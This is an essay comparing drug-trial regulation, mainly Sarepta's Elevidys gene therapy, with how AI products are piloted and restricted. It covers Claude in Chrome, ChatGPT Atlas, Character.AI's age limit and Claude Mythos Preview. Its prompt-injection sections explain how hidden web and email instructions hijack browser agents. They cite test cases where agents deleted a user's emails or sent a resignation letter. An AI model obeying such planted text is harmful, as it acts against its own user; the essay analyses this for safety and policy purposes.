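Merrell's thalidomide and TGN1412 were both unapproved when they injured people, but Elevidys was on the market. By July 2025, almost 1,000 patients had received this gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease, according to a letter from its maker, Sarepta (2025). That month the FDA asked the company to stop shipping it, after three people treated with Sarepta gene therapies had died. Sarepta refused but gave in three days later. Within another week, the FDA agreed that it could resume shipments for patients who could still walk.

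Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which affects about one in 3,300 boys. Boys with the disease cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that keeps muscle cells intact, so they gradually lose the ability to walk, and many die in their twenties or thirties. The dystrophin gene is too big for the viruses that carry genes into cells, so Sarepta designed a shortened version. A single infusion delivers it to the muscles, which produce "micro-dystrophin", a protein about a third of the normal size. Doctors cannot remove the treatment once they have given it, so a halt protects only people who have not yet had it.

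### Approval before proof of benefit

The FDA first approved Elevidys in June 2023, for children aged 4 and 5, through accelerated approval. This route lets the agency rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, when a serious disease has no good treatments. For Elevidys, the surrogate endpoint was the amount of micro-dystrophin in the muscles. In its announcement, the FDA acknowledged that a clinical benefit "has not been established".

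The company has to supply the missing evidence through a confirmatory trial, and if the trial fails, the FDA can narrow or withdraw the approval. Meanwhile, the company may sell the product at full price. *US FDA approves Sarepta's gene therapy for rare muscular dystrophy* (Leo and Samal, 2023) reported a list price of $3.2 million. If the therapy had still been investigational, Sarepta could at most have recovered its direct costs. Accelerated approval therefore weakens the financial reason to finish testing, although Sarepta's confirmatory trial had already enrolled all its participants.

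That trial compared Elevidys with a placebo in 125 boys aged 4 to 7. After a year, the treated boys were ahead by 0.65 points on a scale of movement ability, the trial's main measure. If Elevidys did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 24% of the time. The usual limit is 5%, so the trial missed its goal. Carey (2023) reported the failure that October in *Sarepta sinks as Elevidys misses DMD endpoint in confirmatory trial*.

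Eight months later, the FDA widened the approval. Peter Marks, who ran the center responsible for gene therapies, gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged 4 and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. He again overruled the agency's reviewers, as BioPharma Dive reported he had in 2023. The reviewers had written in a memo, quoted by MedCity News, that the data did "not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness" in patients of any age who could walk.

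In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks relied on the trial's secondary measures. Treated boys improved by 0.64 seconds more than the placebo group at getting up from the floor, and by 0.42 seconds more over ten meters. Researchers name one main measure in advance because a trial with many measures will often show a benefit on some of them by luck. If a useless drug is tested on five independent measures, the chance that at least one passes the 5% significance test is 23%. Luck is not a very convincing explanation of Marks's two best results, since for each of them a useless drug would produce a difference that large less than 0.5% of the time. It is less clear how much an improvement of about half a second matters to a child.

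There was far less evidence for patients who could not walk. Eight of them had received Elevidys, in a study without a placebo group. Marks relied on their micro-dystrophin levels and on arm-function scores from six of them, which had fallen less than the scores of 54 untreated patients in a separate study. Eight patients are also too few to show much about safety. If a treatment kills one patient in 100, there is a 92% chance that it will kill none of the patients in a study of eight.

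### Three deaths and the reporting deadlines

BioWorld reported the first death from liver failure after Elevidys in March 2025, and Sarepta knew of a second by June. Both patients were teenagers who could no longer walk. Doctors set the dose by body weight, so a teenager weighing 60 kilograms gets nearly three times as much virus as the average boy in the confirmatory trial. The larger dose could plausibly have caused the deaths, but nobody has shown that it did. In June, Sarepta stopped shipping Elevidys for patients who could not walk.

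The third patient was a 51-year-old man with a different disease, limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. He was in a phase 1 trial of SRP-9004, another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus, and had never received Elevidys.

Because he was in a trial, section 312.32 of the FDA's investigational drug rules set the deadlines for reporting his illness. The sponsor must report a fatal or life-threatening reaction within 7 days of first hearing of it. For other serious reactions, the sponsor has 15 days, which start only when it decides that the case qualifies. Both deadlines cover only "unexpected" reactions, but liver failure can count as unexpected even if the drug is known to affect the liver, as long as the study's documents mention only milder damage.

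Sarepta (2025) says it reported the man's liver failure to the FDA on June 20 and his death on July 3. The public learned of the death on July 17, a day after the company held a conference call about its restructuring. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said the company had considered the death "neither material nor relevant", according to BioPharma Dive. The reporting deadlines did not require anyone to tell the public, including families deciding whether to give a child a treatment that used the same virus. Laws on reporting AI incidents also need to specify who must be told.

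The FDA had been slow to act on thalidomide partly because it did not know who had the pills. In this case, it had known about the man's illness for four weeks and his death for fifteen days before it acted, the day after the news became public. Analysts quoted by BioPharma Dive suspected that the agency was responding to the headlines.

### What the FDA could order and what it could only request

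On July 18, the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on clinical hold. It cited an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, one of the grounds listed in section 312.42. The FDA can also put a phase 2 or 3 trial on hold if its design plainly cannot answer the study's question. The agency normally tries to settle the problem with the sponsor first, but it can skip this step if participants are in immediate and serious danger. It can give the order by telephone and has 30 days to explain it in writing. During a hold, the sponsor may not start any new participants on the drug, and those already taking it normally stop. The trial can resume only when the FDA agrees.

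The order did little for people in the SRP-9004 trial, which had finished dosing before the man died. Sarepta had also just decided to shelve that product and several others. A clinical hold applies only to studies, so it could not stop sales of Elevidys. The agency's powers over a marketed product take longer to use or depend on the company's cooperation.

| Power | What the FDA must do first | What happened in 2025 |
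|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | Establish one of the listed grounds | Limb-girdle trials stopped on July 18 |
| Request to stop shipments | Nothing, but the company may refuse | Sarepta refused on July 18 and agreed on July 21 |
| Compulsory label change | Notify the company of new safety information and consider its response | Notice on June 20, new label on November 14 |
| Compulsory withdrawal | Give notice and offer a hearing | The FDA did not attempt it |

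The FDA took two and a half years to force a drug for preventing premature birth off the market, according to BioPharma Dive. A later forced withdrawal took 232 days, even though Congress had since given the agency more power over products with accelerated approval. Elevidys had full approval for patients who could walk, which would have made withdrawal harder. The FDA can suspend a biologic's license more quickly if it has grounds to revoke the license and finds a danger to health. But it would have had to defend that finding for patients who could walk, and none of the three people who died was in that group.

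### Why Sarepta gave way

Sarepta refused on the basis of the same distinction, saying that it had no new safety signal in patients who could walk and that SRP-9004 had a different dose and manufacturing process. This was a reasonable reading of the deaths, although the shared virus was a good reason to look again. Sarepta also had a strong financial interest in continuing. Analysts had expected Elevidys to bring in more than $2 billion a year, and the company had about $1 billion of debt due in 2027.

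When Sarepta agreed to the pause on July 21, Ingram said in the company's announcement that "maintaining that productive working relationship" with the FDA "required this temporary suspension". Sarepta did not say that the evidence had changed. The FDA was reviewing the Elevidys label, had just stopped the company's trials, and would judge its future products. It had also revoked a designation meant to help Sarepta use the same virus technology in several products. Together, these powers gave the agency influence that it lacked under the withdrawal rules alone.

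The practical side of stopping was easy. One company made Elevidys and shipped it to known treatment centers, and the label already included instructions to test patients' livers every week for three months. Merrell had no comparable way to find the people who had taken thalidomide. The maker of a beta AI agent can usually identify its users too, and can cut off access faster than Sarepta could. But it rarely needs a regulator's permission to launch its next product, so it has less reason to comply with a request it is free to refuse.

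During the pause, the FDA announced that it was investigating the death of an 8-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys. A link to the treatment would have undermined Sarepta's argument about walking patients. On July 28 the agency concluded that the death was unrelated and recommended that shipments for walking patients resume, Sarepta announced. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* reports that the agency did not explain how it now viewed the three earlier deaths, and suggests that opposition from patients played a part in the decision.

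The evidence about patients who could walk had hardly changed in those ten days. Either the original request was too broad or the FDA dropped it too soon. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because nobody had specified in advance what would justify a halt.

### How a trial decides when to stop

Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, typically several physicians and a statistician who are independent of the sponsor. They meet at planned intervals and see the results for each treatment group, which the sponsor and investigators normally do not see. They can recommend that the trial continue, change, pause or stop. The sponsor makes the final decision, but would have trouble explaining to the FDA why it ignored a warning. US rules require such a committee only for certain emergency research without consent, so in most trials the sponsor decides whether to have one.

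The committee cannot simply recommend stopping the first time a result passes the 5% test. If the drug is useless, one test at the end of the trial has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an effect. If the committee tests five times at equal intervals and stops at the first "significant" result, the chance rises to about 14%, and with ten tests it is about 19%. Random results drift up and down as data accumulate, and each extra test is another opportunity to catch them at an extreme. Five separate trials would have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The chance is lower within one trial because each test includes the data from the earlier ones.

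Statisticians correct for this with a stopping boundary, which requires stronger evidence at each look to keep the overall risk at 5%. The table shows two common boundaries for five looks. For the trial to stop at a given look, the p-value must be below the number shown.

| Share of data collected | Pocock boundary | O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
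| 60% | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes it almost impossible to stop a trial because of a chance run of good early results, and its final test is nearly as lenient as it would be without interim analyses. The Pocock boundary makes early stopping easier but requires a stricter final test.

These boundaries mainly prevent investigators from declaring success too soon. Committees usually accept weaker evidence of harm, because a needless pause tends to do less harm than another injury. For example, suppose that a 5% rate of serious liver injury is tolerable and a 20% rate is not. If a trial must pause when two of the first ten patients are injured, there is a 9% chance of needlessly pausing a tolerable treatment and a 62% chance of pausing a dangerous one. Requiring three injuries lowers those chances to 1% and 32%. A protocol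 may require a pause after a single death.

Such rules are harder to apply once a product is on sale, since there is no placebo group and doctors do not report every injury. Sarepta did assemble a panel of specialists after the second death. The panel proposed giving patients who could not walk an additional immune-suppressing drug, sirolimus, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Therapeutics Announces Update on ELEVIDYS Label, Company Restructuring* (2025). But the company had picked the panel, and the panel's task was to make the treatment safer.

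### Families and critics

Many families feared losing Elevidys more than they feared its risks. Boys with Duchenne lose muscle while they wait, and they would not regain it if a treatment were approved later. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, a large patient group, promised to "protect access" in its July 18 statement and demanded transparency from Sarepta and the FDA. Sarepta told families that the choice should remain with them and their doctors.

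The argument is strongest for a boy who is about to lose the ability to walk and has no comparable option. It also depends on his parents knowing the risks, and they could not have weighed the third death before July 17. Every treated patient also develops antibodies to the virus, and doctors are advised against giving Elevidys to anyone who already has high levels of them. A boy who gains little from Elevidys may therefore be unable to have a better gene therapy that uses the same virus.

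The consumer group Public Citizen called both approvals ill-advised, mainly because Elevidys had not clearly been shown to work. It had missed the main goal in both of its large randomized trials. Public Citizen also criticized an FDA director for overruling the agency's scientific staff each time. European regulators declined to recommend approval in July 2025, The Medicine Maker reported. The critics' case is strongest for patients who could not walk. A placebo-controlled trial in these patients was already under way when Marks extended the approval, and the FDA could have waited for its results. Until then, these patients would have received Elevidys mainly in trials, with closer monitoring. That would not necessarily have prevented both deaths, since the FDA's reports of fatal liver failure came from a trial as well as from ordinary treatment.

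### The narrower label

In November 2025 the FDA ended the approval for patients who could not walk. According to an FDA safety notice (2025), the new label carries a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about fatal liver failure. The label also includes an instruction for patients to stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months after the infusion. The change came 147 days after the FDA formally notified Sarepta of the risk, although Sarepta had stopped supplying patients who could not walk in June.

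In its approval letter, the FDA (2025) also requires Sarepta to follow at least 200 treated patients for a year or more, with regular liver tests. The study should give a good estimate of how often the treatment injures the liver, but it is less suited to counting deaths. If fatal liver failure occurs in one patient in 500, a study of 200 has only about a one-in-three chance of including a case.

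By July 2026, Elevidys sales were declining, Sarepta had lost most of its market value over two years, and a new chief executive was replacing Ingram, according to *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026). In August the FDA (2026) added an authorized antibody test to the label to help doctors choose suitable patients, and reminded Sarepta that the liver study was still open. The study's final report is due in April 2030, almost seven years after Elevidys went on sale.

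## Claude for Chrome: a browser agent piloted with 1,000 users

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a browser agent to 1,000 people. As at the start of a drug trial, the plan was to begin with a small group of volunteers, tell them the risks, and admit more people as the evidence improved. Within four months every paying customer could use the agent. The safety figures Anthropic published during that time came from its own tests, not from a count of what had happened to its users.

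### The pilot and its limits

Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic later renamed Claude in Chrome, is a Chrome extension that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms on sites where the user is already logged in. To join the pilot, people needed a subscription to Max, Anthropic's most expensive plan, and had to wait for an invitation. Max cost $100 or $200 a month, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*. In *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), Anthropic asked for testers who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and did not have safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups.

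Users decided which sites Claude could access, and by default it asked them before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. An experimental "autonomous mode" asked much less often. Anthropic blocked Claude from sites with financial services, adult content or pirated content, and advised users to avoid sites with financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information. Users had to remember the advice about legal and medical sites for it to protect them, while the block worked whatever they did, provided the site was on Anthropic's list.

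### How prompt injection works

An agent has to read text that strangers wrote, and the model receives it in the same form as its user's instructions. Developers train the model to give priority to the user, but the training doesn't always work. An attacker can therefore try prompt injection, which means putting a command in a web page, email or shared document in the hope that the model obeys it. The attacker doesn't need to break into the user's computer, and the user may see nothing unusual, for example if the command is in white text on a white background.

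In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude was working through a user's inbox when it read an email that appeared to come from the user's employer. The email asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary, and Claude deleted the user's emails.

Anthropic explained in November 2025 that browsers make the problem worse in two ways. Attackers can hide instructions in any page, advertisement or embedded document, and an agent that follows them can do many of the things its user can do online.

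### What the first tests measured

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the agent in autonomous mode on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as commands in invisible form fields or in a tab's title, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic had worked on defenses against this kind of attack in particular, so the 0% result shows that it fixed some known vulnerabilities but is much weaker evidence about undiscovered ones.

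The 11.2% is a rate per attack, so a user's risk also depends on how often their agent encounters attacks. A user in the default mode might also have refused the harmful step. However, the 123 cases are not independent evidence, because they were drawn from 29 scenarios and an agent that resists one version of a trick will often resist the others.

Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. He doubted that anyone should release such an agent without completely reliable protection. He gave Anthropic credit for writing mostly about the risks and for making users approve important steps by default. But he did not think it reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about those risks.

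That last objection is also a problem for informed consent, which protects people only if they can judge what they are agreeing to. In medicine, an ethics board can reject a study even if many people would volunteer for it.

### From 1,000 users to every paying customer

Anthropic wrote at the start that it wanted to get the attack rates "much closer to zero" before making the agent more widely available, but it did not give a number. The table lists the later steps, based on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) and the company's announcements.

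| Date | Who could use it | New abilities | Safety results announced with the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release | 11.2% of attacks succeed |
| September 16 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue in the background | None |
| September 29 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs | None |
| November 24 | All Max subscribers (now a "beta") | Scheduled tasks; carrying out an approved plan without asking again | 1.4% with the best model |
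| December 18 | All paid plans | Repeating tasks that the user has recorded | No new figures |
| August 2026 | All paid plans ("generally available") | Approving its own actions | 0% to 0.3% on a harder test |

In the first expansion, after three weeks, Anthropic increased the number of users tenfold and gave the agent more to do. Two weeks later, it also changed the default model. Drug researchers try not to change a drug while giving it to more people, because if a new problem appears, they may not be able to tell which change caused it. Software companies change their products constantly, and some of Anthropic's changes made the agent safer, but the first 1,000 users had tested a different agent from the one the next 9,000 received.

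The November step had much better evidence. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 10.7% with the older model Sonnet 4 and the original safeguards to 1.4% with the new model Opus 4.5 and improved safeguards. Most of the gain came from the safeguards. Without safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against both Sonnet 4 and its successor Sonnet 4.5, and the improved safeguards cut both rates to about 2%. Anthropic added that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

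By August 2026 newer models had beaten Anthropic's original test even without extra safeguards, so the company retired it. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Two additional layers now protect the model. Probes scan each page or email for likely injections and warn Claude about them, and a classifier blocks any action that doesn't match the user's original request. With both layers running, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5. Against Fable 5, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, all in scenarios Anthropic considered low-severity.

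The same evaluation shows that readers could not have predicted from the November 2025 figure of 1.4% how well a stronger attacker would do. Anthropic retested Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available that November, and 16.7% of the new attacks succeeded, roughly twelve times the earlier rate. Without those safeguards, 17.6% succeeded, so the safeguards stopped about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. In the November test, they had stopped more than four-fifths. The comparison is not exact, because the tests also differ in other respects, including how the model reasoned and how Anthropic graded the results.

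In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that a malicious browser extension could manipulate several agents, including Claude in Chrome. Tests with hostile web pages and emails do not measure that danger, which is another reason for caution about the latest zeros.

Anthropic has relaxed some of the pilot's limits as measured attack rates have fallen. By November 2026, the agent's standard side panel approved low-risk actions automatically, and the agent asked for permission to use financial sites instead of being blocked from them. Anthropic's safety guide, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, gives an attack rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 on the company's internal test of known techniques, but strongly advises against using the agent for financial accounts, legal documents or medical information. Anthropic's *Get started with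 Claude in Chrome* describes the agent as "still risky". The safety guide also lists the agent as "in beta in the Chrome browser", three months after Anthropic announced general availability, so the company does not use these labels consistently.

### ChatGPT Atlas, a wider launch

OpenAI released a rival in October 2025, when Anthropic's agent was still limited to Max subscribers who had joined the waitlist. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced a complete browser for Mac users worldwide, including those on the free plan. The browser's agent mode, labeled a preview, was open immediately to all Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

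OpenAI's limits applied to what the agent could do. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and on sensitive sites such as banks it paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts, which left an attacker with less to steal. OpenAI reported thousands of hours of red-teaming and warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack. Unlike Anthropic, it did not include an attack success rate in the announcement, so prospective users could not tell from it how large the risk was.

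Fortune (2025) reported that within two days, users had posted examples of successful attacks. In December OpenAI described a new class of attacks discovered by its automated attacker, some of them unlike anything in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent came across a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a more resistant model and gave it to all Atlas users. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concluded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

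Both companies found serious weaknesses after release. A small pilot exposes fewer people to such weaknesses, but Anthropic had given up most of this advantage by the end of 2025. Neither company published how many users attackers had harmed, so it is unclear from the announcements whether the narrower start prevented any losses. OpenAI retired Atlas in August 2026 and moved its browsing agent to a desktop app and a Chrome extension.

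### What 1,000 uneventful users would prove

Suppose that 1,000 people use an agent for three weeks and none of them suffers a serious loss. If each user's chance of such a loss is *p*, the probability that none of *n* users suffers one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest value of *p* compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this probability 5%. When *p* is small, that value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

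With 1,000 users, the true rate could therefore be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a million users would suffer 3,000 serious losses every three weeks, and someone who used the agent for a year would have about a 5% chance of at least one. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 users with no serious event. Anthropic's second group, of 10,000, could at best have ruled out rates above 3 in 10,000.

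The rule also holds only if the company hears about every loss. If half the victims never notice or report their loss, the upper limit doubles, to 6 in 1,000 for the first group.

The calculation is a reasonable guide to an agent's ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong item, if later users resemble the earlier ones and the product stays roughly the same. It does not hold for deliberate attacks, partly because criminals may ignore a product until it has many users. It also assumes that users' outcomes are independent, like patients' reactions to a drug. But every copy of an agent has the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds one can use it against everybody. An email that works 1.4% of the time would hijack about 14,000 agents if a million of them read it.

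Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will work. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that has resisted a trick once is likely to resist it again, but an attacker can learn from each failure and change the next attempt. Drug side effects do not adapt in this way, although viruses can evolve resistance to a drug. For attacks, the number of skilled people who have tried to break the agent matters much more than the number of ordinary users who have had no trouble with it.

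### Volunteers who paid

People in the pilot were far better informed than the patients who took thalidomide from Merrell's doctors. They had applied to take part, and Anthropic had published the failure rate in the announcement inviting them. But Anthropic accepted only customers who paid at least $100 a month, whereas a drug sponsor needs special permission to charge trial participants.

That fee also covered Max's other services, and many participants had probably subscribed before the pilot existed. But early access is an attraction of an expensive plan. A company that sells early access has less reason to finish testing than a drug sponsor does.

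The participants were also self-selected. People who spend that much on AI and join a waitlist for a risky extension probably know more about computers than the average customer, and are more likely to notice when an agent behaves oddly. Anthropic's request for testers without sensitive setups was a sensible precaution, much like excluding frail patients from an early drug trial. But it made the pilot less informative about the office workers who gained access in December, whose browsers may contain confidential documents.

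Nobody outside Anthropic had to approve the pilot or its expansion. An ethics board might well have accepted the original plan, because the group was small and the warnings were frank. It would probably have asked more questions in September about the evidence for admitting 9,000 more people and about which findings would make Anthropic stop. It might also have asked about people who had not agreed to take part, such as those whose private messages were in a participant's inbox.

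### Terms of use in place of consent

Anthropic's warnings covered much of what a consent form would. In them, Anthropic explained the purpose of the pilot, described the main risk with figures, and told users how to reduce it. The legal terms, by contrast, determined who would pay if something went wrong.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect during the pilot, says that customers use the company's services "solely at your own risk" and receive them "as is", without warranties. Where the law allows, the terms limit Anthropic's total liability to the greater of $100 and the customer's fees for the previous six months. For Max subscribers, the limit is $600 or $1,200, depending on their plan, even if Anthropic's negligence caused the loss. Customers also agree to cover Anthropic's costs if their use of the product leads to a claim against the company. Anthropic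 printed these clauses in capitals so that customers would see them.

The terms make customers responsible for all the agent's actions. Anthropic repeats this in its safety guide, which lists purchases and published messages as examples. The guide makes no exception for actions that the agent approved on its own or that an attacker's hidden instructions caused. A user who asked for a summary of some emails might therefore have to argue with Anthropic over whether a resulting purchase was made "on your behalf".

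OpenAI's terms are similar. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, offer beta services "as-is" and disclaim any warranty that users' content will be secure. They make users responsible for the actions of its agents and require users to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lists OpenAI's liability limit as $100 or the fees for the previous twelve months.

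US rules prohibit waivers like these in drug trial consent forms. AI companies can reply that ordinary software comes with similar terms, that a bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, and that unlimited liability might deter them from running pilots. These points are fair for small losses and honest mistakes, but less persuasive when a company knew of a weakness and was slow to fix it, since the user could neither see nor repair it.

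The "beta" label makes little difference to Anthropic's individual customers in this respect, because the same terms cover its finished consumer products. Unlike a drug awaiting approval, Claude in Chrome was on sale before it became generally available, and its users already bore most of the risk.

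## Character.AI and Claude Mythos Preview: two reasons to restrict who may use a system

Anthropic picked the first users of its browser agent from volunteers on its most expensive plan. Drug trials instead choose participants partly to keep out people whom the drug is especially likely to harm. Medicine's rules for research on children are strict but still allow useful studies. For sixteen years, however, early trials excluded most women who could become pregnant, which left doctors knowing too little about how drugs affect women.

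AI companies also exclude some people from using their systems, for two different reasons. The chatbot company Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 to protect them. Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because users might harm others with it.

### Children in research

US rules allow drug research on children, since doctors would otherwise have to guess at children's doses. But the rules limit a study's risk according to what the child might gain from it. The eCFR's *Additional Safeguards for Children in Clinical Investigations* lists four kinds of study. An ethics board can approve the first three itself, while the fourth also needs a decision by the FDA commissioner.

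| Risk and benefit | Main further conditions | Parents' permission |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | None | One parent can be enough |
| More than minimal risk, with a possible direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
| Slightly more than minimal risk, with no direct benefit | The study is likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition | Normally both parents |
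| Any other study | It addresses a serious problem for children's health or welfare, and the commissioner consults experts and the public | Normally both parents |

Minimal risk is roughly the risk of everyday life or a routine checkup. Researchers normally need the agreement, or assent, of children who are mature enough to give it, as well as their parents' permission. The board can waive assent when a trial is the only way to get an important treatment, so parents can enroll a seriously ill 8-year-old who objects to needles.

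### The women left out of early trials

Thalidomide also made regulators cautious about pregnancy. To protect a possible fetus, the FDA recommended in 1977 that early-phase trials exclude anyone who could become pregnant, except women with life-threatening diseases (Embryo Project Encyclopedia, *General Considerations for the Clinical Evaluation of Drugs (1977)*).

The policy seems to have had effects beyond its intended scope. According to the FDA, women's health advocates argued that it discouraged the inclusion of women in later trials, and some people worried that it also affected the women covered by the exception. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined drugs approved between January 1988 and June 1991. According to an FDA timeline, it found that the trials had too few women, given how many had the diseases in question, and that companies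 often had not analyzed whether men and women responded differently. Body size, hormones and body fat can change how a person processes a drug, so a dose that suits men may not suit women.

The following July, the FDA (1993) revised the policy and asked for better study of these differences. But about a quarter of some 4,000 later trials still excluded women of childbearing age solely because they could become pregnant, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Plans to Get Tough On Clinical Trials That Don’t Include Women*.

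The exclusion probably protected some fetuses from untested drugs. But once a drug was approved, women took it anyway, with less monitoring than they would have had in a trial. Pregnancy tests and contraception could have prevented much of that harm without leaving such a large gap in the evidence.

### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters, including ones that other users created. By late 2025 it faced several lawsuits over harm to minors. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for regulation, describes claims that the company's products contributed to multiple teenagers' suicides and encouraged teenagers to be violent toward their families. Such claims are hard to prove because the same distress may lead a teenager first to a chatbot and later to suicide.

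On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, Nolan (2025) reported. Until then, teenagers could chat for two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower gradually. Teenagers kept access to some other features, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

The company then had to work out who was under 18. Techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* describes an in-house model that estimates a user's age from the type of characters they chat with and other information. Character.AI also planned to use outside services such as Persona, an identity-checking company. TechBriefly (2025) reported that it might use facial recognition or government-issued ID if those checks were not enough. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but the age-checking plan raised questions from the start, according to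 Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

An age check can miss minors and mistake adults for minors. Suppose that 2 million of a service's 20 million users are under 18, and that the first check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would miss 200,000 minors and flag 900,000 adults, so a third of the people it flagged would be adults. A stricter check would catch more minors, but more adults would have to provide a face scan or a passport. Software that estimates age from a face is commonly off by a few years, so it is much better at telling a 10-year-old from an adult than a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

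Teenagers can also try to get around the age check by borrowing an older sibling's ID, picking the characters that adults tend to pick, or moving to a chatbot that does not ask their age. To judge whether an age limit works, outsiders would need to know how often the check misclassifies teenagers as adults and adults as teenagers, measured on users of known age. They would also need some idea of where the excluded teenagers went.

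Under the research rules for children, an ethics board would have reviewed the product before any 14-year-old used it. If the board thought the risk was more than minimal, it would have had trouble approving open-ended chat as entertainment, because the chats were not meant to treat the child or to produce knowledge about a disorder. A company that believed the chats helped lonely teenagers could have proposed a small study to test this. Character.AI instead gave minors access first and excluded them after the lawsuits. The ban may well have been right by then, but it made it harder to learn which teenagers the chats had helped or harmed, and whether a safer version was possible.

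### Age limits in law, and in bankruptcy

California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, about two weeks before Character.AI's announcement. Since January 2026, the law has required companies that know a user is a minor to tell the user that they are talking to an AI and to remind them every three hours to take a break. It does not require companies to check users' ages or bar minors.

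By August 2026, legislators in other states had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a technology policy think tank. Ambrose considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective ideas copied from social media bills, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, took the opposite view after OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Such a version protects only those whom the company recognizes as teenagers, which is a good argument for some kind of age check but does not show that every chatbot needs one.

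Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A coalition of 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the states' notice covers age checks, child safety and the sale of user data.

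The bankruptcy exposes two weaknesses of a voluntary age limit. A new owner may drop it, whereas the rules on investigational drugs bind whoever owns the drug. And a company that checks users' ages by analyzing their chats or collecting their IDs builds up sensitive records that its creditors may want to sell.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous because it was extremely good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Knowing about a flaw can help a criminal break into a system as well as help a defender repair it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line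 of code in a video program, which automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic therefore announced that it would give the model only to selected organizations. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay. It hoped participants could fix the worst flaws before other AI developers had models that could find them.

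In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet security requirements, and a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members were in countries friendly to the United States, according to press reports quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, and on that estimate at most about one in a thousand had them.

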